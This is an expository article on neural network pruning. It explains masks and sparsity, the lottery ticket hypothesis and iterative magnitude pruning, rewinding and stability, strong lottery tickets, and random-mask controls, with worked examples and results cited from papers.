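# Pruning as subnetwork extraction: whether large networks contain good smaller ones, and how the extraction decides their quality

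## Subnetworks, masks and what "good" can mean

Pruning removes weights, or larger parts such as neurons and layers, from a neural network to leave a smaller network that does nearly the same job. Engineers prune to save memory, energy and computing time. The practice dates from around 1990. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used second derivatives of a network's error to estimate how much each weight mattered, and deleted the ones that mattered least. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, by Babak Hassibi and David Stork, followed a few years later and also adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

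Pruning is based on the belief that large networks contain smaller ones good enough to replace them. People often confuse different versions of this belief. A subnetwork may be good after training or without any training, and the network that contains it may be trained or random. Distinguishing these cases requires some notation.

### Weights and masks

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts are called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one unit feeds into the next. Large models have a great many parameters; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

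θ denotes the full list of a network's weights. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and m⊙θ is the entry-by-entry product of the two lists. This product keeps each weight whose mask entry is one and sets the rest to zero. The remaining weights form a subnetwork of the original, or dense, network. This notation follows *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018).

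Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, so 60% sparsity leaves 40%, but usage varies. Frankle and Carbin apply the word to the fraction that remains, so their 21% is a sparsity of 79% in the sense used here. Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, report "density", which is also the fraction remaining, and count only the weight matrices open to pruning. They exclude the embedding table, which turns words into numbers, so a "half-pruned" model that started with 8.0 billion parameters can still have 4.5 billion.

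Take a layer with four inputs and two output neurons. Each row of its weight matrix holds the weights leading into one neuron:

```
W  =   0.9   -0.8    0.5    0.1
      -0.2    0.6   -0.3    0.05
```

Suppose the goal is 50% sparsity, and the rule is to keep the largest weights, ignoring their signs. Three masks follow, depending on where the zeros may go:

```
unstructured      2:4          structured
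1  1  1  0        1  1  0  0     1  1  1  1
0  1  0  0        0  1  1  0     0  0  0  0
```

Unstructured pruning can put zeros anywhere. The 2:4 pattern, a compromise that some Nvidia chips can exploit, keeps exactly two weights in every group of four. Structured pruning removes whole units, here the second neuron, which shrinks the matrix to a single row. The weights in W have a total size of 3.45, of which the unstructured mask keeps 2.8, the 2:4 mask 2.6 and the structured mask 2.3. This order is expected because, as Barker and colleagues point out, the set of all masks includes every structured one, so at equal sparsity the best unstructured mask never scores worse than the best structured one.

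Unstructured masks need extra storage because a computer has to record the positions of the remaining weights. For one matrix of OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, Barker and colleagues calculate that a common sparse format at 50% sparsity needs about 1.5 times the memory of the dense matrix, while removing whole heads needs half. The speed disadvantage of unstructured masks is shrinking. *LEAP* (2026) cites recent software that uses them to speed up models on ordinary graphics processors.

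### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the context "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is often studied in pruning research, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part has 32 heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. The MLP part processes each position separately, using 14,336 neurons.

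The residual stream connects the parts, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A last step converts the final sum into next-token probabilities.

Structured pruning can remove whole attention heads or neurons from a transformer. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so masking a head removes one term from the sum. In the weight matrices, as Barker and colleagues set out, this deletes a block of rows from the three matrices that feed the head and the matching columns from the matrix that carries its output. Removing a neuron from a simple two-matrix MLP deletes one row from the first matrix and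 one column from the second. Either removal also changes the output of every later component, because the stream it receives is missing a term.

Researchers usually evaluate a pruned language model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigns probability P, perplexity is P^(−1/n). If a model assigns four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, then P is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

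Which subnetwork counts as "good" can depend on the measure, because the one with the lowest perplexity may not be the most accurate on practical tasks. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pruned half of a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design by several methods and retrained each result on the same amount of text. FLAP, which removes whole channels, gave the lowest perplexity, 7.97, and an average accuracy of 66.5% over eight question-answering and reasoning tests. Wanda, which removes single weights, had a worse perplexity of 8.37 but a better average accuracy of 68.1%.

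### Three claims about what a network contains

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that, before training, a dense network with random starting weights θ₀ contains a subnetwork m⊙θ₀ that can be trained alone, from those same weights, to the dense network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Testing the claim requires training both networks. Suppose the dense network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest at step j′ with test accuracy a′. A winning ticket must have j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a, with far fewer weights.

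Two controls strengthen the test. One trains a network with a random mask of the same sparsity, to check whether any small network would perform as well. The other keeps the mask but draws new starting weights, to check whether the wiring alone explains the result. In Frankle and Carbin's small image classifiers, the winning tickets outperformed both controls. It is less clear how widely this holds. Frankle and Dziugaite (2019) noted in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the evidence came from small vision tasks and that the approach had worked poorly on deeper networks.

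Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, made the bolder conjecture that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that already performs as well as a trained network of the subnetwork's size. Such a subnetwork is judged by its test score with every surviving weight still at its random value. They found one in an untrained Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier. It was smaller than a ResNet-34 but matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

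Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why they expect such a subnetwork to exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good trained network. With S subnetworks, the probability that none of them works is about (1−q)^S. If q is one in a billion and S is ten billion, that probability is roughly one in 22,000. The formula assumes that subnetworks are independent draws, but overlapping subnetworks share weights, so it is best read as an intuition for very wide networks, which is how they present it.

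Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, for any target network with suitably bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork whose output stays within any chosen error of the target's. The result depends on removing individual weights. They found the method much weaker when it could remove only whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer.

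Researchers call these untrained subnetworks strong lottery tickets, and Malach and colleagues describe their result as stronger than the original hypothesis. It is stronger in that the subnetworks need no training. But the random network in the proof is much bigger than the target it imitates, while a winning ticket has to match the network it came from. Proving that a huge random network contains a copy of a small trained one does not show that the huge network, once trained, would contain a smaller subnetwork that matches it.

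Compressing a language model relies on a different claim, that a *trained* network contains a smaller one that keeps its abilities. Here θ is the trained weights, and the natural test is to run θ and m⊙θ on the same tasks and compare scores. The choice of tasks matters a good deal, because a subnetwork can still produce grammatical text after losing the ability to do arithmetic. In the search for a circuit, the set of components behind one particular behaviour, the subnetwork only has to reproduce that behaviour.

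Many pruning pipelines keep training the surviving weights, so the model they finally test is m⊙θ′, whose new values θ′ were not in the original network. Its score reflects both what the mask preserved and what the model learned from the extra training.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by comparing pruned models with networks of the same design trained from random weights. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it and retrained it on 50 billion more. They trained the networks with random starting weights on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. When Wanda removed single weights, the pruned model scored 68.1%, compared with 61.6% for training from scratch on 50 billion tokens and 67.2% on 250 billion. When whole layers were removed, the figures were 64.4%, 60.7% and 66.2%. In both cases, the inherited weights gave the pruned model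 an advantage over training from scratch on 50 billion tokens. But training from scratch on all 250 billion beat layer pruning and came within one point of single-weight pruning.

Confirming one of these claims does little to confirm or rule out the others. Training changes the weights, so a trained network that prunes well may or may not have contained a winning ticket at initialization.

### Existing and being cheap to find

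All three claims are about whether a subnetwork exists, not how much computation it takes to find one. Frankle and Carbin found their winning tickets by training the dense network in full, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the rest, usually over many rounds, which takes more computation than the training it was meant to save. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that the evidence for winning tickets is strong, but conclude that years of effort have produced no practical way to identify them before training. Ramanujan and colleagues leave the weights unchanged but learn a score for each one by gradient descent, over 100 passes through the data, so their search avoids little of the computation that training requires.

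Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best strong lottery ticket in a random network. Malach and colleagues observe that such a method could also efficiently learn the best small network for any data, which is impossible in general under those assumptions.

Trained language models are an easier case, because the dense model already exists and a quick pass over a little sample text can yield a usable mask. That mask may not be close to the best one, and there are too many masks to try them all. A network with d weights has 2^d masks. The eight weights of the small matrix above allow 256, of which 70 keep exactly four weights. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B allow about 10^308, and its eight billion weights allow a number about 2.4 billion digits long.

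The best mask is hard to find partly because there are so many masks, and partly because weights interact. If each weight contributed independently, the best mask would simply keep the weights with the largest contributions. When all four inputs to the small matrix are 1, its outputs are 0.7 and 0.15. The unstructured mask changes them to 0.6 and 0.6. The second output rises because the mask removes the −0.2 and −0.3 that offset the 0.6 in that row. Of the 70 masks, the one with the smallest squared error keeps 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, which gives outputs of 0.6 and 0.05. It keeps the smallest weight by magnitude and discards the third largest. The best mask also depends on the data. If only the second input is 1 and the rest are 0, the unstructured mask gives exactly the right outputs, while the other mask is off by 0.6.

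Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, state the same problem for a single layer of a language model, where the aim is to choose the mask that least disturbs the layer's outputs on sample text. They note that even this is intractable to solve exactly, and that popular methods such as Wanda ignore interactions between weights, which leaves much avoidable error. *SparseSwaps* (Zimmer, Roux and colleagues, 2025) took finished masks and repeatedly swapped a removed weight for a kept one, and this alone cut the error within a layer by up to 60% compared with Wanda.

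However, a smaller error within each layer does not guarantee a better model. When Roux and colleagues let their optimiser remove any weight, it often reduced the layer error substantially but produced worse perplexity than the simpler methods. It consistently beat those methods only when most of the weights that Wanda rated highest were protected from removal. Barker and colleagues found a similar problem when they minimised the total score across a whole model. This removed almost all the weights from a few parts, and quality collapsed until they set a minimum density for each part.

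Every practical method is therefore a heuristic in two respects, since it searches approximately and minimises only a stand-in for the model's real performance. If a model performs badly after being pruned to 70% sparsity, the method used has failed to find a good subnetwork of that size, but one may still exist.

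## Winning tickets: subnetworks that train as well as the whole network

Most of the evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis comes from a single search method. In symbols, Frankle and Carbin predict that some mask m satisfies three conditions:

```
j′ ≤ j        a′ ≥ a        ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|
```

As before, the dense network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The mask m stays fixed during training and contains ‖m‖₀ ones, and the dense network has |θ| weights.

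Frankle and Carbin also offered a conjecture, which they labelled untested, about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. They suggested that when SGD trains a dense network, it finds a well-initialised subnetwork and trains that. This would make large networks easier to train because they contain more subnetworks and so are more likely to contain a good one. Finding tickets does not establish the conjecture, because a subnetwork that can reach full accuracy alone may not be the part responsible for the accuracy of the whole network when that is trained.

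*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that people often use one name for both claims, and does the same on the grounds that the conjecture is the more interesting claim about training. The review also qualifies a popular summary, in which some subnetwork is decent at the task from the start and training merely reinforces it. "Decent" may mean better than guessing but worse than a simple linear classifier, and the subnetwork's weights still change a great deal. This is consistent with Frankle and Carbin's finding that the weights in their tickets moved further during training than the other weights.

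### Iterative magnitude pruning

The search method is iterative magnitude pruning, or IMP. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Draw random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Find the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest trained magnitudes, and fix them at zero.
4. Return every surviving weight to its saved value in θ₀, and go back to step 2.

A weight that starts at 0.02 and grows to 0.7 survives pruning and returns to 0.02, while a weight that starts at 0.6 and shrinks to 0.01 is removed. The mask therefore contains information from the end of training, even though it is applied to the initial weights.

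After k rounds, the fraction of weights left is 0.8^k, which is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin's figures for LeNet, their smallest network, are 51.3%, 21.1% and 3.6%, because they pruned the output layer at half the rate of the others. LeNet has about 266,000 weights, so fifteen rounds leave roughly 9,500. Reaching that point takes fifteen training runs, and testing the result takes one more. One-shot pruning trains the network only once before removing all the unwanted weights together and resetting the rest.

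### The original results

Frankle and Carbin trained LeNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image. With moderate pruning, all four networks trained faster and scored higher than their unpruned versions.

| Network | Largest speed-up over dense | Largest gain in test accuracy |
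|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.6 times, at 79% sparsity | 0.3 points, at 86.5% sparsity |
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times, at 91.2% sparsity | 3.4 points, at 95.4% sparsity |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times, at 90.8% sparsity | 3.5 points, at 88.9% sparsity |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times, at 84.9% sparsity | 3.3 points, at 73.6% sparsity |

Speed means the number of training steps to the lowest validation loss, not hours of computing. The advantages shrank with further pruning. LeNet's accuracy fell back to that of the dense network at 96.4% sparsity, while the convolutional networks stayed more accurate than their dense versions until about 98%. The gains seem to come from less overfitting, because both dense and pruned networks could fit nearly all the training examples, but the pruned ones did better on new images.

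One-shot pruning also produced winning tickets, but larger ones. In LeNet, they were more accurate than the dense network up to about 95% sparsity, but trained faster only between 32.5% and 82.4% sparsity. Repeating the cycle produced tickets that trained faster and were more accurate at small sizes.

The hypothesis takes its name from a control called random reinitialisation, which gives the ticket new starting weights. At 79% sparsity, the LeNet ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster with its original starting weights than with new ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. With new weights, accuracy fell below the dense network's at about 79% sparsity, compared with about 97% for the original weights. The wiring also mattered, as Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept or slightly improved their accuracy after reinitialisation at moderate sparsity.

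In 2019, Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported that pruned networks train well from new random weights, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. The two groups had mostly looked at different sparsities. In a comparison on VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Dziugaite found that reinitialised subnetworks matched the dense network up to 80% sparsity, as Liu's group had said. Beyond that, their accuracy declined steadily, while subnetworks with their original starting weights matched the dense network up to 99% sparsity. A very large network can apparently lose most of its weights before it matters whether the remaining ones start from their original values.

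### Failure on deeper networks

Even that result needed a special training schedule. When Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 at its usual learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each update, IMP found no winning tickets, and the subnetworks trained no better from their original starting weights than from new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the subnetworks came within a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy. They succeeded fully only with warmup, which raised the learning rate gradually from zero over 10,000 steps. For a small ResNet, warmup worked at a rate of 0.03, but no setting the researchers tried worked at the standard 0.1. Frankle and Carbin later described these adjustments, in a paper with Dziugaite, as brittle and without a principled justification.

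ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, was harder still. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) reset subnetworks to their initial weights and compared them with both controls at high sparsity. The scores are test accuracies in percent.

| Network | IMP ticket | Random mask | IMP mask, new weights | Ticket's shortfall from dense |
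|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 0.1 |
| VGG-16 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 2.8 |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 2.4 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 2.4 |

Frankle and colleagues conclude that in the failed cases neither the mask nor the starting weights gave an advantage. That is slightly too strong for ResNet-50, where the ticket beat a random mask by 0.6 points. But that gain is small compared with the 2.4 points by which the ticket trailed the dense network, which a winning ticket should match.

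### Error barriers and rewinding

The explanation they found has to do with chance. SGD shows a network its training examples in random order, often with random crops or flips, so two runs from identical weights can end in different places. Instability analysis measures how much this matters. Frankle and colleagues took a network at step k of training, made two copies and trained both to completion with different random orders. Then they blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions and measured the test error E of each blend:

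```
barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1−α)W₂)  −  [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2
```

The proportion α runs from 0 to 1. If the two copies have errors of 8% and 10%, and the worst blend has an error of 59%, the barrier is 50 points, and the straight line between the two solutions passes through networks with very high error. If the barrier is close to zero, the solutions are *linearly mode connected*, meaning both runs ended in the same low-error region despite their different random orders. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if its barrier was under 2 points, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

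Of the dense networks, only LeNet was stable at initialisation. For the others, the worst blends did no better than random guessing. Stability came with a little training: after 2,000 steps for ResNet-20, or 3% of the run, and after 18 of 90 epochs for ResNet-50. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

The same measurement separated the subnetworks where IMP succeeded from those where it failed. At the highest sparsities, the tickets from LeNet, and those from ResNet-20 and VGG-16 found with warmup or a low learning rate, were stable and matched their dense networks. The tickets from standard ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were unstable and did not match theirs. Frankle and Carbin had chosen warmup only because it produced tickets. It also produced stability, which suggests that the two are linked.

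If subnetworks fail because they are unstable at step 0, and networks become stable soon afterwards, starting the subnetworks a little later should help. Rewinding changes step 4 of IMP so that each surviving weight returns to its value at an early step k rather than at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues found that subnetworks became stable when rewound to step 500 for ResNet-20, epoch 5 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 for Inception-v3. The subnetworks matched the dense networks' accuracy from almost the same rewinding points.

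Frankle and Dziugaite found that a ResNet-50 subnetwork, pruned in one shot to 70% sparsity, matched the dense network's accuracy when they rewound its weights to epoch 4 and retrained it. An Inception-v3 subnetwork pruned the same way to the same sparsity matched its dense network when rewound to epoch 6 of 171. With iterative pruning, a ResNet-50 subnetwork matched the dense network at 80% sparsity when rewound to epoch 6. When they reset the ResNet-50 subnetworks to step 0 or gave them new random weights, accuracy fell at every level of pruning.

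Frankle and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that, for a dense network that reaches accuracy a in T steps, there is an early step k and a mask m such that the subnetwork m⊙θ_k reaches at least accuracy a in at most T−k further steps. Because the starting weights are no longer random, they called these subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets".

Frankle and colleagues found that networks still had a good deal of training left when they became stable, so rewinding to that point did not simply restore a nearly finished network. At epoch 6, Inception-v3 misclassified about 40% of test images, against 22% at the end of training. The surviving weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still two to three times closer to their initial values than to their final ones. However, the subnetworks had clearly inherited something from the dense network's first few epochs.

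Rewinding also works only up to a certain sparsity, which depends heavily on how oversized the network is. For ResNet-20, random masks matched the dense network up to 20% sparsity, and IMP masks with rewinding matched it up to 86.6%. For VGG-16, which has about fifty times as many weights, the limits were 83.2% and 98.8%. At sparsities where random masks also match the dense network, a successful ticket is no evidence that IMP has found a better mask than a random one.

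Frankle and Dziugaite suggest that a short delay helps so much because a sparse network is less able to recover from a bad update, and bad updates do the most damage in the first steps. For LeNet, they also measured the distance between a subnetwork's final weights when trained alone and the final values of the same weights in the dense network. The distance was 48 for tickets and 76 for random masks. This suggests that a ticket succeeds partly because its training ends near the solution that the dense network found.

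Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a training method that is stable from the start, and found that even large networks could then be reset to their initial weights and still yield winning tickets. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation, because they changed the stability and winning tickets resulted. But their experiments also supported the view that tickets retrain to the same regions as before. They conclude that IMP could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network, so they doubt that the hypothesis can show how to train networks with less compute.

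Attempts to find tickets without first training the dense network have had limited success. According to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), finding tickets near initialisation efficiently and at the best known accuracy is still an open problem. In October 2026 Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues wrote in *AC/DC on a Budget* that masks chosen before training and then held fixed often fail to match masks derived from dense networks. Frankle said in 2023, "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets" (quoted by Jeffares and van der Schaar), although he thought the original paper still had lessons for how researchers do science.

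### Language models

There is less evidence on language, and the best of it is old. In *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) tested the hypothesis on translation from English to German. Their largest model, a transformer with 210 million parameters, scored 28.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation) at 67% sparsity, against 29.2 for the dense version. The pruned model is not a winning ticket in the original sense, because they used rewinding and required only that tickets beat random subnetworks.

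An earlier study by Trevor Gale and colleagues had found that random subnetworks of transformers did about as well as tickets. Yu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Gale's group having pruned in one shot and without rewinding. Their own subnetworks did worse when they left out either rewinding or repeated rounds of pruning, and leaving out the repeated rounds did more harm. They could remove 90% of the weights from a small recurrent language model, an older design that reads text one word at a time, without making its predictions noticeably worse. With one-shot pruning, the same model did worse than random subnetworks once 80% of its weights were gone.

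Later papers on language models use "ticket" to mean part of a model that has already been trained. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) takes its "initial" weights from a model already trained on a large body of text and examines which parts of that model suffice for further training. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) also starts from a pretrained model, and finds that many random subsets of its weights are enough for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

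Nobody appears to have run the original test on a modern large language model, and doing so would be extremely expensive. If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, finding a ticket at 79% sparsity takes seven complete pretraining runs, and testing it takes one more. The experience with ImageNet suggests that rewinding would also be necessary.

The nearest evidence comes from models that are sparse from their first training step. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025) reports results for RigL, one method of training such models, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The dense model had a perplexity of 22.21, while RigL's models had 22.34 at 40% sparsity, 23.79 at 60%, 29.87 at 80% and 53.76 at 90%. So a language model can train almost as well with 40% of its weights missing, but not with 90% missing. This does not show that the model contains a winning ticket, because RigL keeps changing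 the mask during training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) explains that such methods learn the connections and the weights together and do not inherit a mask from a dense network.

### What a ticket preserves

A ticket consists of a mask and a set of starting values, and researchers have tried to work out which features of those values matter. Hattie Zhou and colleagues found an early clue in 2019. According to *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, they replaced every positive starting weight in a ticket with one constant and every negative one with the negative of that constant, and the ticket still trained well. When they randomised the weights completely, including their signs, the advantage disappeared.

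Another group then found that copying signs to a fresh network did not help much. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) proposed a reason for the conflict in *Find a Winning Sign*. Most image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them and then apply a learned scale and a learned shift. The scales start at 1 and almost always remain positive, and the shifts start at 0. Nearly all the information in these parameters is therefore in their magnitudes, which experiments that copied only signs had discarded.

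To test the idea, Oh and colleagues began with learning rate rewinding, a variant of IMP that skips step 4, so the surviving weights keep their trained values and only the learning-rate schedule restarts. They took a *signed mask* from the resulting subnetwork, which records whether each weight is absent, positive or negative, and applied it to networks with new random magnitudes. The new networks trained to about the accuracy of the original subnetwork when the trained normalisation parameters were copied too, but the signs did not help without those parameters.

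They then removed the need for those parameters with a method called AWS. During each training pass, AWS sets the normalisation parameters to a random blend of their current and initial values, so the network learns weights that still work when those parameters are reset. On ImageNet, dense ResNet-50 scored 75.26%. A randomly initialised network with an AWS signed mask scored 74.65% at 73% sparsity and 73.65% at 86%. With signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding, the scores at the same sparsities were 73.20% and 71.94%.

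This improves considerably on the original ImageNet results and works with any random starting magnitudes, but it still falls 0.6 points short at the lower sparsity. The starting point also isn't really untrained, because it uses the signs of a trained network's weights. Random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so imposing those signs reverses about half of them. The signs hold only one bit per surviving weight, far less than a full set of trained values, but obtaining them still requires training a network. Oh and colleagues say that finding a winning ticket remains an open problem.

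Nittala and colleagues offer a possible reason why dense training produces these signs so well. They studied AC/DC, a method that alternates between training the whole network and only a subnetwork. When the removed weights came back at the start of a dense phase, many were close to zero but received large gradients, so they could easily grow or change sign. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, most of the weights in the final subnetwork had reached their final signs by the end of the first dense phase, and most later corrections also came in dense phases. This fits the success of rewinding, since a few epochs of dense training may be enough to correct many of the signs that a subnetwork would struggle to correct alone.

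Knowing that the signs of the weights matter doesn't explain what the weights compute. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) addresses this with a network small enough to read directly. The network has to decide whether a logical formula is true. The formula has several clauses and is true if at least one of them holds. Each clause holds when four particular inputs are all on. A neuron can detect a clause by giving positive weight to all four inputs. Neurons that count against a "true" answer tend to develop a different pattern, with one positive weight and three negative. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

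The codes are not visible in the weights that get pruned. The network first mixes its inputs with a matrix C₀, so the pruned matrix W₁ acts on mixtures. Multiplying the two gives C₁ = W₁C₀, which shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. Bebchuk and Shavit call this the feature space. Take a neuron with two weights, 0.5 and 0.8, and a mixing matrix that turns two inputs into their sum and their difference:

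```
dense:   0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.8 × (1, -1)  =  (1.3, -0.3)
pruned:  0.5 × (1, 1) +  0  × (1, -1)  =  (0.5,  0.5)
```

If the neuron's code requires two positive responses, the dense version has one wrong sign and the pruned version has none. Removing a weight changes the neuron's response to every input, and it can complete a code without training. In one run, the dense network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Applying the final mask to the initial weights, which kept 25% of them, gave an accuracy of 0.856 before the subnetwork was trained. Training then raised the accuracy to 0.963.

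Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of positions in feature space, where a position is a pairing of one neuron with one clause. The positions in a good ticket start close to the codes that the network will need, and several different masks can produce the same set. They compared tickets with random masks, each of which kept 256 first-layer weights spread over 32 neurons. Accuracy was 0.736 with the random masks, 0.767 with the tickets, and 0.771 with a dense layer that had twice as many weights. Under both kinds of mask, about 37% of all positions started within one wrong sign of a code. Among the positions that went on to hold finished codes, however, 69% started that close in the tickets, compared with 55% under the random masks. Rewinding the tickets to epoch 10 raised their figure to 79%.

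This is close to a direct test of the old conjecture, though on a small scale, and the result is mixed. SGD does select among the promising positions, completing some and abandoning others, especially on neurons where many near-codes already compete for the same weights. But it also builds codes at positions that looked unpromising at first. After pruning, it often puts a code on a different neuron than in the dense network. Tickets recovered only about 53% of the dense network's codes in their original places, though random masks recovered just 20%.

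Bebchuk and Shavit say they have explained tickets only for small networks that compute logical formulas, and they do not expect these particular codes to appear in other architectures. Even within the toy model, the choice of ticket mattered less as the network grew. Different selection rules gave clearly different accuracies at 75% sparsity with 16 neurons, but every rule they tried came close to the maximum with 256 neurons.

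## How special the chosen subnetwork is

The value of a careful search depends on how rare good subnetworks are. A search is necessary if the network contains only one, but if most subnetworks of the right size would work, picking one at random is just as good and requires no search. The random-mask control from the lottery ticket experiments helps to distinguish these cases.

That control can flatter a pruning method, because chosen masks usually thin some layers more than others. Suppose a network has one layer of 100 weights and another of 900, and a method keeps 50 in each. A random mask with the same total keeps about 10 and 90, so it may do worse only because it starves the small layer. Two stricter controls avoid this. Shuffling within layers preserves the number of weights in each layer and randomises their positions. Rewiring also preserves the number of connections into and out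 of every neuron. In the masks below, each row is a neuron and each column an input:

```
chosen       shuffled     rewired
1 1 1 0      0 1 0 0      1 1 1 0
1 0 0 0      1 0 1 1      0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0      0 0 0 1      1 0 0 0
```

All three masks keep five weights, but only the rewired mask keeps the same number in each row and column as the chosen mask. If a shuffled mask trains as well as the chosen one, the pruning method's only useful decision was how many weights to keep in each layer.

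### Random tickets

Two groups ran the shuffling test in 2020. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested plain magnitude pruning and three methods designed to score the weights of an untrained network (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow). SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes the weights with the smallest products. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, SNIP matched the dense network up to 89.3% sparsity, compared with 20% for uniformly random masks and 96.5% for magnitude pruning after training. Yet shuffling within layers did not hurt any of the four methods, and GraSP did equally well when it was inverted to keep the weights it rated worst. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that the distribution of the surviving weights hardly changes when the mask is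 randomised, which is a likely reason.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the subnetworks on the real data. Neither this corruption nor shuffling lowered the accuracy of SNIP, GraSP or one-shot lottery tickets reset to their initial weights.

They then dropped the search. In their "random tickets" for a ResNet with L layers, the share of weights kept in layer l is proportional to (L−l+1)² + (L−l+1), except that the final layer always keeps 30%. In a 32-layer network, the share kept in the seventeenth layer is about a quarter of the share kept in the first. Within each layer, the weights to keep are chosen at random. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network scored 94.62.

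| Subnetwork | 90% sparsity | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, reset to initial weights | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random ticket | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |

The random tickets equalled lottery tickets that had failed to match the dense network, falling two points short at 90% sparsity. In VGG-19, both kinds matched the dense network at that sparsity, but this is a weak test because VGG-19 is so oversized. Learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values of the surviving weights, beat the random tickets by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

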